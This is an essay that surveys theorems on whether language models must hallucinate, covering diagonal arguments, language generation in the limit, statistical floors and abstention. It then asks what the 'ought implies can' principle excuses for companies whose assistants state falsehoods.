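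Bowen Xu argues for inevitability without a diagonal construction. He distinguishes false memorisation, where a model contradicts its training data, from false generalisation, where it extrapolates from that data incorrectly. A developer can in principle correct every error of the first kind. He considers errors of the second kind inevitable in an open world, where tasks are unlimited. He illustrates the limits of past experience with Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that expects to be fed every day because it always has been, until it is slaughtered. Adding a second model to filter out the errors does not solve the problem, since the filter also has to generalise to new cases.

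The turkey's experience did not guarantee its prediction, but the prediction could still have been right, as it would have been every morning for a turkey kept as a pet. For a system that faces an unlimited variety of tasks, at least one error is overwhelmingly likely. But this is a judgement about the world, and Bowen Xu has not derived it from his assumptions in the way that Theorem 1 follows from a list of models.

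### Generating from an unknown language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, ask a different question and reach a positive answer. In their setting, a language is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly chooses one language from a list of candidates that the generator knows. The adversary reveals that language's strings one at a time, in any order, but must eventually reveal every one. After each string, the generator must output one that the adversary has not yet revealed. It gets no feedback on its outputs. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to the language.

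Suppose numbers stand in for strings, and the candidates are all the sequences of evenly spaced whole numbers, some with a lowest member and others running forever in both directions. The adversary reveals 5 and 11. Every candidate that contains both also contains 17, 23, 29 and so on, so the generator can safely output those without determining whether the spacing is 6, 3, 2 or 1, or whether the sequence continues below 5.

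A player who had to name the language might never settle on the right answer. Suppose the adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and continues upwards until the player guesses "all whole numbers from 0 up". The player must eventually guess this, because it could be the right answer. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the player guesses "from −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on. Over the whole game the adversary reveals every whole number, positive and negative, so the language is the set of all of them, but the player keeps returning to wrong guesses. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that identifying a language from examples is impossible in general, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that generating from it is much easier.

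Their algorithm works for every countable list of candidate languages, meaning any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each turn it considers a longer stretch of the list and keeps the languages that fit the strings revealed so far. It then generates from the last of these that lies inside every earlier one it kept. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that the true language eventually passes this test permanently. Any language later in the list that also passes lies inside the true one, so all its strings are valid.

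Hallucination in this setting is therefore temporary, although the algorithm can never determine whether it has stopped hallucinating. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend the result to prompts, provided that every candidate language contains arbitrarily long continuations of the prompt. A question with one short correct answer would not meet that condition. They can also handle prompts with as few as one valid continuation, but this generally requires giving the algorithm extra power to compare the candidate languages with simpler ones.

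### Validity against breadth

The algorithm achieves validity by narrowing its output. In the number game, a generator that has seen 5 and 11 can safely produce 17, 23 and 29 even if the language contains every whole number. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the algorithm's early errors to hallucination and its later narrowness to mode collapse, a fault in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They leave open whether every successful method must give up breadth, which *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) also discusses.

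Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answer that for most lists of candidates, no generator in a large class can be both valid and broad. The class includes models that predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They assume the training examples are drawn at random from the true language rather than chosen by an adversary.

Suppose that a generator in the number game has a range of possible outputs at each turn, and that this range must eventually match the unseen part of the language exactly. While the adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, the range must at some point settle on the unseen numbers from 0 up, in case that is the language. The adversary then reveals −1, waits for the range to settle again, and repeats this with −2, −3 and so on. If the language is the set of all whole numbers, the range is too narrow each time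 it settles. The generator could include the negative numbers from the start, but it could then produce invalid numbers if the language began at 0.

Both requirements are strict. Kalavasis and colleagues call a generator consistent only if the chance that its range includes any invalid or already seen string tends to zero as the training set grows. Breadth requires the range to include every unseen valid string. A model that kept a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing some false sentence would be inconsistent however much data it had. Most language models give every possible next token some probability unless the developer cuts off the unlikely ones, so they would be inconsistent regardless of the theorem. The conclusion that a broad model must hallucinate means only that some false output remains possible, and the theorem sets no minimum for how often it occurs.

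The result also assumes that the generator sees only valid strings. If it also receives invalid strings labelled as invalid, it can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable list. In the number game, the generator could keep −1 in its range until the adversary listed it as invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that the feedback developers use in post-training could serve the same purpose as these labelled strings. This exception may matter more to developers than the theorem, since they can add such feedback to training.

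### Breadth under a deadline

A less demanding notion of breadth also removes the conflict. Kleinberg and Wei rank strings by preference, so that simple proofs, for example, might come before complicated ones. They then measure the share of the language's highest-ranked strings that the generator eventually produces, moving the cutoff further and further down the ranking. By this measure, an algorithm can permanently stop hallucinating and still cover half of the language. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary also takes turns and can reveal the other half first.

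In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) give each string a deadline, with earlier deadlines for higher-ranked strings. A string counts towards breadth only if the generator outputs it in time. They prove that for some lists of candidates, any generator that eventually stops hallucinating can end up with a share of zero, however generous the deadlines.

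Suppose one candidate language is the set of all positive whole numbers, and each of the others consists of the square numbers together with all the numbers up to some limit. The adversary begins as if the limit were 10. A generator that must eventually stop hallucinating has to stop producing non-square numbers above 10, such as 11 and 12, because they may be invalid. The adversary can wait until it stops, and then until the deadlines for the first million numbers, or as many as it likes, have passed. Only 1,000 of the first million are squares. The adversary then repeats the process with a higher limit. If the language was the set of all positive whole numbers, the generator has missed nearly all of it by avoiding numbers that might have been invalid.

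A generator can cover more of the language on time if it keeps taking some risk of invalid output. Ganju and colleagues describe a randomised algorithm that covers half of the language on time while its hallucination rate, the share of its outputs so far that are invalid, falls towards zero. The deadlines must grow faster than in proportion to rank. With proportional deadlines, the share covered on time can be zero even when this kind of hallucination is allowed. They also show that if the string at rank i is due by turn i², the hallucination rate must fall more slowly than 1 divided by the square root of the number of turns. Ignoring constant factors, that benchmark is 1% after 10,000 turns and 0.1% after a million.

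So a generator in this game must occasionally output falsehoods to achieve timely breadth. But the rules don't let it mark an output as a guess. A person in the same position could say that 11 might belong to the language, and that statement would not be false even if 11 did not belong.

### From formal worlds to deployed models

The results differ in what they require of the system and in what they count as true.

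| Result | Must the system answer? | Over which inputs? | Against which truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | On at least some inputs outside its training data | All finite texts | A computable rule that contradicts the models |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Yes | Any request, with a body of data that grows without limit | All true facts, and the output must also be verifiable from the data |
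| Shi and colleagues | Yes, since refusal is a failure | All finite texts | A rule that contradicts the models, whether programs stop, or text too complex to store |
| Bowen Xu | Yes, where a person could infer the answer | Unlimited tasks, including future ones | The facts, or an accepted standard |
| Kleinberg and Mullainathan | Yes, with a new string every turn | No input, or a suitable prompt | An unknown language from a known list |
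| Kalavasis and colleagues | Yes, and it must be able to produce every unseen valid string | No input | An unknown language, known only from valid examples |
| Ganju and colleagues | Yes, with a new string every turn and a deadline for each to count | No input | An unknown language with ranked strings |

Xu and colleagues argue very briefly that their result applies to real models, because real models are computable and the formal world is part of the real world. The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is true in a limited sense, because someone could write a program that computes the bottom row of the diagonal table and ask a deployed model about it. If the model answered the question at its own position on the diagonal, it would be wrong. This supports the claim that a model that always answers will err on some possible question.

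The argument applies to the questions people actually ask only if the answers to those questions behave like the bottom row, which Xu and colleagues do not try to show. They list as a limitation that their theory does not explain hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities, and giving a birthday or a lift's capacity is presumably such a problem. Banerjee and colleagues also assume the step they most need to argue for, since they let the body of data grow without limit and do not show that the difficulty remains when it is finite.

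The papers on language generation are more cautious about what their results mean in practice. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare their algorithm's early errors to hallucination only as a high-level analogy, and Ganju and colleagues concede that the prediction of inevitable mode collapse is perhaps increasingly out of step with how models behave. The adversary in these papers may also present examples in the most misleading order possible, whereas a developer chooses the training data. Still, the conflict between validity and breadth seems closer to a real assistant's situation than the diagonal argument does. An assistant that tries to cover every truth has to go beyond what its examples establish, as a base model does when it supplies a birthday that was not in its training data.

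## The case that a model can avoid hallucination by answering less

Most of the results in the preceding section require the system to answer every time, or count a refusal as a mistake, but real assistants can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues make this point in their 2025 paper, under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", and support it with an example of a machine that never hallucinates.

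### The database and the calculator

The machine is the database with a calculator described earlier, which outputs "I don't know" when it cannot look up or calculate an answer. If the entries are correct and the calculator works, it will never give a false answer.

This machine is a language model in the formal sense, and a computer can run it, so Xu and colleagues' third theorem applies to it. The theorem doesn't contradict the claim that the machine never hallucinates, because they count most of its "I don't know" responses as failures.

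The example shows that some system can avoid hallucination, but not that a developer could turn a base model that writes essays and explains tax law into an assistant that never states a falsehood. It also relies on facts that do not change. An entry naming a city's current mayor would become false when a new mayor took office unless someone updated it.

There is some evidence that ordinary models could learn to decline in a similar way. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers identified a model's hallucinations from its internal state, the probabilities it gave to words, or its answers to further questions. So a model often contains a usable sign that it is guessing. But a model that used this sign to decide when to decline would still give some false answers, because the sign is usually, but not always, right.

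### How abstention escapes the statistical floor

The floor on errors about arbitrary facts is the singleton rate minus δ and some small terms. A model that declines to answer can have a large δ. Suppose the training source answers 70% of birthday questions with a date and 30% with "I don't know", and a model answers all of them with "I don't know". That is the only response to which the model gives a probability above the threshold of 1/364. It makes up all of the model's output but only 30% of the training text, so δ is 0.70.

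In general, if μ(c) is the share of prompts that ask question c, and α(c) is the probability that the source gives a real answer to it, then for a model that always abstains

δ = Σ μ(c)·α(c).

The theorem's miscalibration term is 0.70, the share of training prompts that have real answers. The classifier built from the model rejects every date, so its only mistakes are rejecting the true ones, and 2·err_iiv is also 0.70. The lower bound on the error rate is therefore 0.70 − 2/364 − 0.70, which is slightly below zero. The model's actual error rate is zero, which satisfies the bound, but any error rate would.

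A model can avoid the floor without abstaining on everything. Suppose it copies the source on every question whose answer appeared in its training data and says "I don't know" to the rest. The questions with known answers add nothing to δ, because the model and the source treat them alike. On the remaining questions, the source sometimes gives a date and the model never does, so δ equals the missing mass, which is about the singleton rate. In the earlier example with 100 million training examples, the floor was about 0.18 − δ. With δ at about 0.20, the floor falls below zero, and the model still gives about 80% of the real answers the source would give.

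Large miscalibration here means only that the model says "I don't know" more often than its source does. The model could still judge its own ignorance accurately. For example, it might consider all 365 dates equally likely for a stranger's birthday and therefore decline to answer. An assistant's users care little whether it claims to know birthdays as often as the people who wrote its training text did. Pretraining naturally produces a small δ, but there is no obvious reason to preserve it in a finished assistant.

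Abstention also helps with questions whose answers are too hard to compute. Kalai and colleagues apply their theorem to requests to decrypt a coded message, where they also count "I don't know" as a valid response. Abstention does not help where it isn't allowed, as in their theorem about questions with exactly one valid response.

### Errors that are infinite in number but rare

Suzuki and colleagues prove that a certain training method can almost always bring a model's hallucination probability below any chosen level, if the training set is large enough. This probability is the chance that the model gives an unacceptable output to an input drawn at random from those it will face. The training questions must come from the same distribution as the users' questions, and every training answer must be acceptable. The proof requires no assumptions about grammar, meaning or which answers are right.

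The proof uses an algorithm called Rote Memorizer, which stores every training question with its answer. It returns the stored answer if a user asks one of those questions, and an empty string otherwise. As the training set grows, the chance that a user's question is not in it falls towards zero.

Suzuki and colleagues count an empty string as a failure unless it is an acceptable output. But an empty reply states nothing, so under the strict definition Rote Memorizer never hallucinates, whatever the size of its training set. It is much like the database machine. Their theorem establishes that Rote Memorizer's coverage approaches 100% as the data grows.

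The main difficulty is the amount of training data that Suzuki and colleagues' proof requires, which grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, it exceeds 10³⁰ examples even if nearly all questions have 20 characters or fewer. A cleverer method would not solve the problem in general, because they also prove that any method trained on too little data fails at least half the time on average for some correct answers and some pattern of questions. A developer who knew nothing about how long users' questions tend to be could not calculate in advance how much data would be enough.

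They reply that these are worst cases, and that real language has regularities that should greatly reduce the data needed. This is reasonable for grammar and arithmetic, but regularities don't help a model learn a birthday that nobody has written down. Suzuki and colleagues attribute the errors users meet to the data and the algorithms, whether or not anyone could realistically prepare better ones. This is a claim about what causes the errors, and if nobody can obtain the necessary data, a developer still can't prevent them, even though no theorem of computability rules it out.

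Rare errors may also be serious. Suzuki and colleagues accept that whether a small probability of error matters depends on the field, but they point out that information theory routinely treats such probabilities as negligible. For example, Claude Shannon's source coding theorem shows that engineers can compress messages efficiently if they accept a tiny chance of losing information.

The comparison is less convincing for an assistant that gives advice, because the hallucination probability counts a wrong load limit for a lift the same as a wrong acronym. A model could also get every question about one subject wrong, such as a rare disease, with hardly any effect on its overall rate, because so few questions are about that subject. And a service that answered a billion questions a day with one error per million would still give a thousand wrong answers a day.

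### The same question in different words

The database machine can give the chemical symbol for gold, but it declines to say which letters stand for gold in the periodic table unless its database contains that wording too. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) investigate what happens when a system tries to handle every wording, which they call consistent reasoning. For example, if John is 178 cm tall and Lisa is 179 cm, a consistent reasoner says that Lisa is taller whichever of them the question mentions first.

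Their main example concerns a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two chemotherapy treatments that deliver the drug at different rates. The system must output how long to use each treatment to make the total time as short as possible. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the patient should receive only the second treatment, for 2 seconds. The question can give each rate as a fraction or as a computer program that calculates the rate to any requested precision.

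If each problem comes in one prescribed wording, there is a system that always answers correctly. But any system that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory. Bastounis and colleagues call this a paradox because the problems are the same in both cases.

A simplified version of the argument shows where the errors come from. Suppose the second rate is exactly 1/2, and a program supplies the first. The system requests more and more precise values and keeps getting 1/2, but at some point it has to stop and answer. Someone who has the system's code can write the program so that it runs a copy of the system on the same question. The program reports 1/2 until the copy answers, then moves the rate slightly up or down to make that answer wrong. If the copy recommends only the second treatment, the program makes the first slightly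 faster.

The system can avoid these errors if it may say "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues describe one that accepts any wording of the question together with a time limit in minutes. Within that limit, it either gives a correct answer with a proof or says "I don't know". Given enough time, it can tell any two different rates apart, but it can never confirm that two rates are equal, because they might differ at the next digit. When the rates are equal, it therefore says "I don't know" however long it runs, even though the problem is easy in that case because any division between the two treatments works.

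Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can determine in advance which questions such a system would eventually answer, so the system has to try each one and give up after a time limit. They call the division between the questions it would eventually answer and those it never would the "I don't know" function.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that a developer who lets the system answer everything cannot build a second program that always judges its answers correctly, even if that program has a correct solution to compare them with. When a problem has several solutions, knowing one of them does not show whether a different answer is also correct. No randomised checker can be right more than half the time on every input either.

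These results give little indication of how often a deployed assistant would fail. The question that makes a system fail contains a copy of the system's arithmetic code, plus up to about 3,300 characters of MATLAB code. For a large language model, that could be far more text than the model accepts as input. Bastounis and colleagues reply that systems also fail on much shorter questions, and show two chatbots from 2024, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced, each solving one version of the treatment problem and getting another wrong. These examples don't show that the paradox caused the mistakes. In the simplified example, the patient would also lose almost no time from the wrong answer, because the two rates are nearly equal.

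In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) cites the theorem to support tests that reward abstention. He does not apply it directly to current models, because he does not claim that they reason consistently in the sense the theorem requires. He also notes that Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that practical methods, such as declining whenever confidence is low, compute their "I don't know" function.

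### Provable statements that a careful system must decline

Imamura finds that abstaining has a similar drawback in mathematics. In a consistent theory that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, some statements have proofs, some have disproofs, and some have neither. A system that abstained only on the last group would lose nothing, because the theory does not settle those statements.

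Suppose a program always replies, saying yes to every provable statement, no to every refutable one, and anything at all to the rest. The statements it says yes to then form a set that contains everything provable and nothing refutable. Logicians have known since the 1950s that no program can decide which statements belong to such a set, so this program cannot exist. A system that always replies and never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or a disproof.

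By searching through all possible proofs, the system would eventually settle every statement that has a proof or a disproof. On other statements the search would never end, and a user could not tell an endless search from a slow one. Imamura therefore distinguishes failing to reply from abstaining. As with the treatment problem, a system that always replies has to stop searching at some point, and will sometimes stop too soon.

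Imamura claims no new theorem of computability and gives no estimate of how often real models err. The result also doesn't apply to arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, or to the elementary algebra of the real numbers, because for each there is a procedure that correctly answers every question the theory settles. Where the result does apply, the lost coverage might still be small in practice. Whatever questions people tend to ask, some finite database of correct answers would cover all but a tiny share of them, though somebody would have to find those answers first.

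### Coverage, breadth and zero error

No single theorem covers all these cases, but the results share a conclusion. Unless a program can settle every question in the domain, a system cannot combine full coverage, breadth and zero error, though it can have any two. A calculator answers every sum correctly but handles nothing else. A base model responds to prompts on any subject, but some of its responses are false. A sufficiently cautious assistant could handle many subjects and state no falsehoods, but would leave some questions unanswered.

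| Result | What it assumes | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | Facts without a pattern, true training data and a calibrated model | A hallucination rate well below the singleton rate | A lower rate in a miscalibrated model |
| Kalai and colleagues, on arbitrary facts | One correct answer per question, "I don't know" also valid, and a small δ | An error rate well below the singleton rate | No errors, if the model abstains where it lacks the answer |
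| Guo and Li | Perfect data but limited memory | Accepting every fact and no falsehoods | Looking facts up in an external database |
| Xu and colleagues | One correct output per input, under a rule that contradicts the models | A training method that succeeds whatever the truth is | Correct answers to the questions people ask |
| Banerjee and colleagues, with the gap in the proof closed | Any program can stand for a request for a fact | A general method for predicting whether retrieval will succeed | Retrieval that succeeds every time |
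| Shi and colleagues | Refusal counts as failure | Zero error on certain constructed or undecidable tasks | Declining those tasks |
| Kleinberg and Mullainathan | A known list of candidate languages | Nothing, since the result is positive | Valid output from some point on, perhaps with little variety |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Only valid examples to learn from | Validity together with full breadth, for most lists | Both, if the generator also sees labelled invalid examples |
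| Ganju and colleagues | Ranked strings with deadlines | Guaranteed timely breadth without continuing errors, for some lists | Timely breadth with an error rate that falls towards zero |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Enough correct examples that resemble users' questions | A floor on the error rate that no amount of data can lower | Errors on infinitely many inputs |
| Bastounis and colleagues | A system that accepts every wording of certain arithmetic problems | Always answering and never being wrong | Never being wrong, with a time limit and "I don't know" |
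| Imamura | Yes-or-no questions in an undecidable domain, and a system that always replies | Correct answers to every settled question | No errors, with abstention on some settled questions |

Kalai and Vempala, Kalai and colleagues, and Guo and Li come closest to saying how often a model must get ordinary facts wrong. Their limits do not apply if a developer lets the model decline to answer and look facts up.

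## What "ought implies can" excuses and what it leaves owed

A company whose assistant has stated a falsehood might argue that nobody is obliged to do the impossible, and that it is impossible to build a general-purpose assistant that answers every question correctly. It would conclude that it had no obligation to build one and does no wrong merely by failing to. The philosophers who developed the first premise wrote about promises, debts and drowning swimmers, so applying it to language models is a reconstruction rather than a position they defend.

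### The principle and what it means by "can"

Philosophers usually associate "ought implies can" with Immanuel Kant. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) quotes his remark that "Duty commands nothing but what we can do". It also quotes his argument that if the moral law commands us to be better people now, we must be capable of it. Kant infers an ability from a duty. The company uses the same principle to infer that it has no duty because it lacks an ability, and both inferences are valid if the principle is true. Someone who is certain that a company ought not to give out false load limits for lifts can therefore conclude that it has some way to avoid doing so. The company can avoid it by making the assistant decline the question.

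In *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, Vranas (2007) takes the principle to mean that an agent has an obligation at a given time only if the agent then has both the ability and the opportunity to fulfil it. His argument has three steps. First, someone who is obliged to do something has a reason to do it. Second, people have reasons to perform only actions they could potentially perform. Third, a potential action is, by definition, one that the person has the ability and opportunity to perform. Vranas admits that the second step may be more controversial than the principle itself. He defends it by pointing out that if people had a reason to do whatever would be good for them, someone under nuclear attack would have a reason to make the missile vanish by waving at it.

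The company's excuse depends heavily on what counts as being able. Vranas uses a generous standard, under which success need not be likely. A chess player can beat an opponent who usually beats her. An action can also be within someone's ability even if it would be unreasonable to expect it of them. But the person must know how to do it, and someone who moves the pieces at random does not know how to play chess, even if every move happens to be legal.

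By this standard, a company that could remove an error only at ruinous expense is still able to remove it. It would have to argue instead that the expense outweighed the duty. Missing knowledge is a better ground for the excuse. A model that has never seen a stranger's birthday might guess the right date, but the company has no way to make it do so. If the model has to name a date, the principle excuses the company for a wrong one.

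Other philosophers interpret the "can" in "ought implies can" differently. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, take it to mean "it is feasible that". Gardner (2013), in *Reasons and Abilities*, asks whether the principle concerns what I can do now, what I could do if my will were stronger, or what is humanly possible. Similarly, a company that says it cannot prevent an error could mean that it cannot do so with its present staff and budget, or that no developer could. The impossibility theorems support only the claim about all developers, and only under the theorems' assumptions.

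### Critics and experiments

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 1984 that "ought" implies "can" only conversationally, in the way that "some of the guests have left" suggests, but does not literally mean, that others have stayed. People often use "ought" to give advice, and advising the impossible is pointless, so listeners assume that the speaker thinks the action is possible. They have no reason to assume this when the speaker is blaming someone. Streumer (2003), in *Does ‘Ought’ Conversationally Implicate ‘Can’?*, replies that Sinnott-Armstrong is committed to a hybrid view, and defends a version of the principle that takes account of tense. *‘Ought Implies Can’: Not So Pragmatic After All* also argues against the conversational account.

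Peter Graham argued against "ought implies can" in 2011 with this case. Suppose a surgeon with an irresistible compulsion is about to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Many people think a bystander may forcibly stop him, although the five will then die. Graham explains this by saying that the surgeon would be acting wrongly even though he cannot help it. A defender of the principle can reply that the patient's right not to be killed is enough to justify the force. We would also restrain a person who was having a seizure and about to knock someone off a railway platform, without thinking that the first person was breaking a duty. On either account, stopping an assistant from giving dangerous answers does not require proof that its developer could have prevented them.

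Buckwalter and Turri tested whether ordinary people accept the principle. In eight experiments, with about 40 people per version of each story, US residents read about someone who could not do something important. In most of the experiments, participants then chose one of four statements about whether the person had the obligation and whether they were able to fulfil it.

| What the person could not do | Share who chose "obligated but unable" or an equivalent |
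|---|---|
| Walter promised to collect a friend from the airport but is in a serious car accident | 80% |
| A lifeguard cannot reach both of two drowning swimmers | 93% |
| A man whose legs have been paralysed since birth cannot save a drowning girl | 95% |
| No human could swim fast enough to save the girl | 95% |

Participants were much less willing to blame people for failing to do the impossible. When Buckwalter and Turri asked a separate group whether Walter was blameworthy, 97% said he was unable to collect his friend and was not to blame. Buckwalter and Turri suggest that the commonsense view may include "blame implies can" but not "ought implies can".

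*Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (Chituc, Henne and colleagues, 2016) compared cases where someone is to blame for being unable to act with cases where he is not. *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) describes the design. Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one story, his car breaks down on the way. In the other, he decides he does not want to go and stays at home until 11:45. Participants read both stories and rated, from −50 to 50, whether it was still true at 11:45 that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. 68% denied it when the car had broken down, and 60% agreed when Adams had stayed at home. In a follow-up experiment, judgments about what the person ought to do were significantly correlated with judgments of blame but not of ability.

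Henne and colleagues conclude that the meanings of "ought" and "can" cannot make the principle true. If they did, competent speakers would reject "he ought to but he can't" as they reject "she is a bachelor but not male". The two sets of experiments gave different results for people who were unable to act through no fault of their own. Most participants thought that Walter still had an obligation after his accident, but most thought that Adams had none after his breakdown. Henne and colleagues nevertheless regard the two sets as consistent.

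Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017) argue in *Does ought imply can?* that people may choose "obligated but not able" simply because it summarises the story, in which Walter first acquires an obligation and later loses the ability to fulfil it. When they repeated the airport experiment with 123 people, the original wording produced the same result, with 88% choosing this answer. When they reversed the two halves of each statement, putting the inability first, the figure fell to 47.5%. When the choice was between "obligated, even if not able" and "not obligated, because not able", only 5% said he was obligated.

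Changing only the order caused a sharp drop, which is a good reason to distrust the original percentages. The 5% may not be a fair measure either, since the word "because" gives participants a reason to deny the obligation. None of the experiments establishes what most people think about the principle, and even a clear majority would not settle whether it is true. There is more consistent evidence that people don't blame someone who is unable to do something through no fault of their own. That helps the company somewhat, because it could avoid blame for a truly unavoidable error even if critics of the principle are right that people can be obligated to do what they cannot do.

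Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, thinks both sides are partly right because "ought" has several uses. It can express an ideal, guide a decision, or assign praise and blame. He holds that "ought" implies "can" when it guides a decision but not when it expresses an ideal. When it assigns blame, it implies "can" unless the person is to blame for the inability. A user who says the assistant ought to have given the right load limit may therefore be correct about the ideal, even if the developer could not have achieved it.

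### Which duty is impossible

Assume from here on that the principle is true. How much it excuses depends on how we word the duty. An assistant that says nothing obeys "do not state what is false" but not "answer every question truly". The theorems give reason to think that nobody can build a general-purpose assistant that answers every question truly, and if so, nobody has a duty to build one. But developers can build a system that declines whenever it has no verified answer, like the database with a calculator, so the principle does not excuse them from the duty not to state falsehoods.

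The company may reply that such a system would be nearly useless. It would have to decline many questions that a less cautious assistant would get right, because nobody can always tell in advance which answers will be false. This is a serious reply, but the company is no longer claiming that it can't avoid falsehoods. It could keep the assistant silent and prefers not to because the answers are valuable, so it has to show that their value justifies the falsehoods that come with them.

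Someone who also has a duty to answer cannot stay silent as easily. Suppose a poison-control centre puts an assistant on its emergency line. A parent whose child has swallowed something needs advice quickly, and "I don't know" may do as much harm as a wrong answer. If the centre must advise every caller and never say anything false, it may be unable to do both. Most companies have no duty to answer until they take one on, for example by promising help or by replacing a service that people depended on. Even the poison-control centre could have the assistant pass difficult calls to a person.

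### Each answer and all of them

Suppose that every answer has a 99% chance of being right and that errors are independent. The chance that 1,000 answers are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. On average, ten will be wrong.

A company could fairly say that it had almost no hope of getting all 1,000 answers right, but that doesn't show that any particular error was unavoidable. A user who received one of the false answers can ask about that answer alone. Perhaps the assistant could have found the correct load limit on the manufacturer's website, and something similar might be true of each of the other nine errors.

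If the company's staff have time to check only 100 of the 1,000 answers, they can check any given answer but not all of them, just as the lifeguard can reach either swimmer but not both. The company then has an excuse for leaving 900 unchecked, but it still has to choose the 100 sensibly. It could not excuse leaving a load limit unchecked because its staff were checking acronyms instead.

The preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965, has the same structure. An author has checked every sentence in her book and believes each one. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she says in the preface that hers surely does too. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, although they cannot all be true. Makinson was writing about rational belief, but a similar point applies to duty. The author has warned readers not to expect a flawless book, but that does not excuse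 a wrong date on page 40 that she could easily have looked up.

Makinson's author also has good grounds for every sentence, and a language model may not. Suppose a model will always be right on 980 questions and chooses at random between two options on the other 20. It will still average ten errors, or 99% accuracy, but the chance of a perfect set of answers is now about one in a million. If the model can tell which 20 answers are guesses, it can remove all the errors by declining 2% of the questions. If every answer instead had the same 1% risk, declining 20 would reduce the average number of errors only from 10 to 9.8. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so it cannot show that the errors were unavoidable.

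Philosophers also disagree about whether separate duties add up to a joint one. According to the agglomeration principle, someone who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to do both. Bernard Williams, who named the principle, was willing to reject it. Without it, a company can have a duty to be truthful in each of 1,000 answers but no duty to get the whole set right, so the impossibility of a perfect set cancels none of its duties. If we accept the principle and a perfect set is impossible, the company must lack at least one of the 1,000 duties. But the argument does not identify which one, so the company cannot use it to show that it had no duty concerning this particular lift.

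In *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, Vranas (2024) describes a race in which every runner has promised to finish first. Each of them can do so, but they may be unable to coordinate well enough to tie. He argues that it is obligatory, in an impersonal sense, that they all finish first, even if nobody can bring this about. Similarly, it might be true that all of an assistant's answers ought to be right, even if nobody has a duty to make them right.

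### Inability of the company's own making

Vranas begins his 2007 paper with a student who promised to hand in an essay by 9 a.m. but went to the cinema instead of writing it. At 8:57 she tells her professor that she can't hand it in and so has no obligation to. The professor objects that people could then escape any duty by making themselves unable to fulfil it. Vranas agrees with the student that her obligation has expired. But he argues that she had it the previous evening, along with an obligation not to do anything that would make her miss the deadline. He concludes that she is to blame for breaking that second obligation and deserves to fail the course.

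He also mentions a driver whose cruise control jammed while the car was accelerating. The court held the driver liable for switching it on, which he could have avoided, rather than for failing to switch it off.

Once millions of people can ask a general-purpose assistant whatever they like, the company that released it cannot make every answer true. Like the driver, the company could have acted earlier, by releasing a narrower product or one that declined more often. But it has less of an excuse than the driver because it can still restrict or withdraw the assistant, so its inability lasts only as long as it chooses to keep offering the product in its present form. Likewise, if the company could escape a statistical floor by giving up calibration, that floor limits it only as long as it chooses to keep the model calibrated.

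However, knowingly doing something that makes some failure inevitable is not always wrong. The publisher of a large encyclopedia can be almost certain that it will print some errors, and few people would conclude that it should print nothing. Unlike the student, who had promised an essay, a company that never promised flawless answers, tested its assistant properly and warned its users may have broken no duty by releasing it. The company therefore loses the excuse by causing its own inability only if the release was itself wrong, for instance because the company ignored evidence that people would rely on the assistant for load limits.

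The principle also does not excuse a company that made no effort. Vranas imagines someone who has every reason to believe that pressing a button at midnight will prevent two trains from colliding, but who carelessly forgets. The button was broken, which the person did not know. Pressing it would have achieved nothing, so the person had no objective obligation to press it, but is still to blame for forgetting. A company that skipped its safety tests could be to blame in the same way, even if the tests would not have revealed the error.

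### Where the remaining duties come from

When people become unable to fulfil an obligation, they often acquire another one. Vranas gives the example of a debtor who is robbed ten minutes before a payment is due. She no longer has to pay on time, but she has to pay as soon as she can. Someone who misses an appointment because of an accident may owe an explanation, though not an apology that admits wrongdoing. In both cases, the person could originally have fulfilled the obligation. If answering every question truly was never possible, there was never a duty to do it, and so nothing for other duties to replace. Any duties the company has must then rest on other grounds.

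In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross held that people have several prima facie duties, including keeping their word, not harming others and making up for wrongs they have done. Each counts in favour of an action, but the others can outweigh it. A company can fulfil all of these duties to a greater or lesser degree without an error-free model. Ross also thought that an outweighed duty keeps some force, so someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to help accident victims should make it up to the person left waiting.

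Williams made a similar point about moral conflict in 1965. When someone acts on the stronger of two conflicting claims, the weaker one remains, and the person can reasonably regret not meeting it. Philosophers call what is left over a moral remainder. Suppose a company is right to let its assistant answer medical questions because the answers help far more people than they harm. The people who received false answers may still have a claim to a correction or to help.

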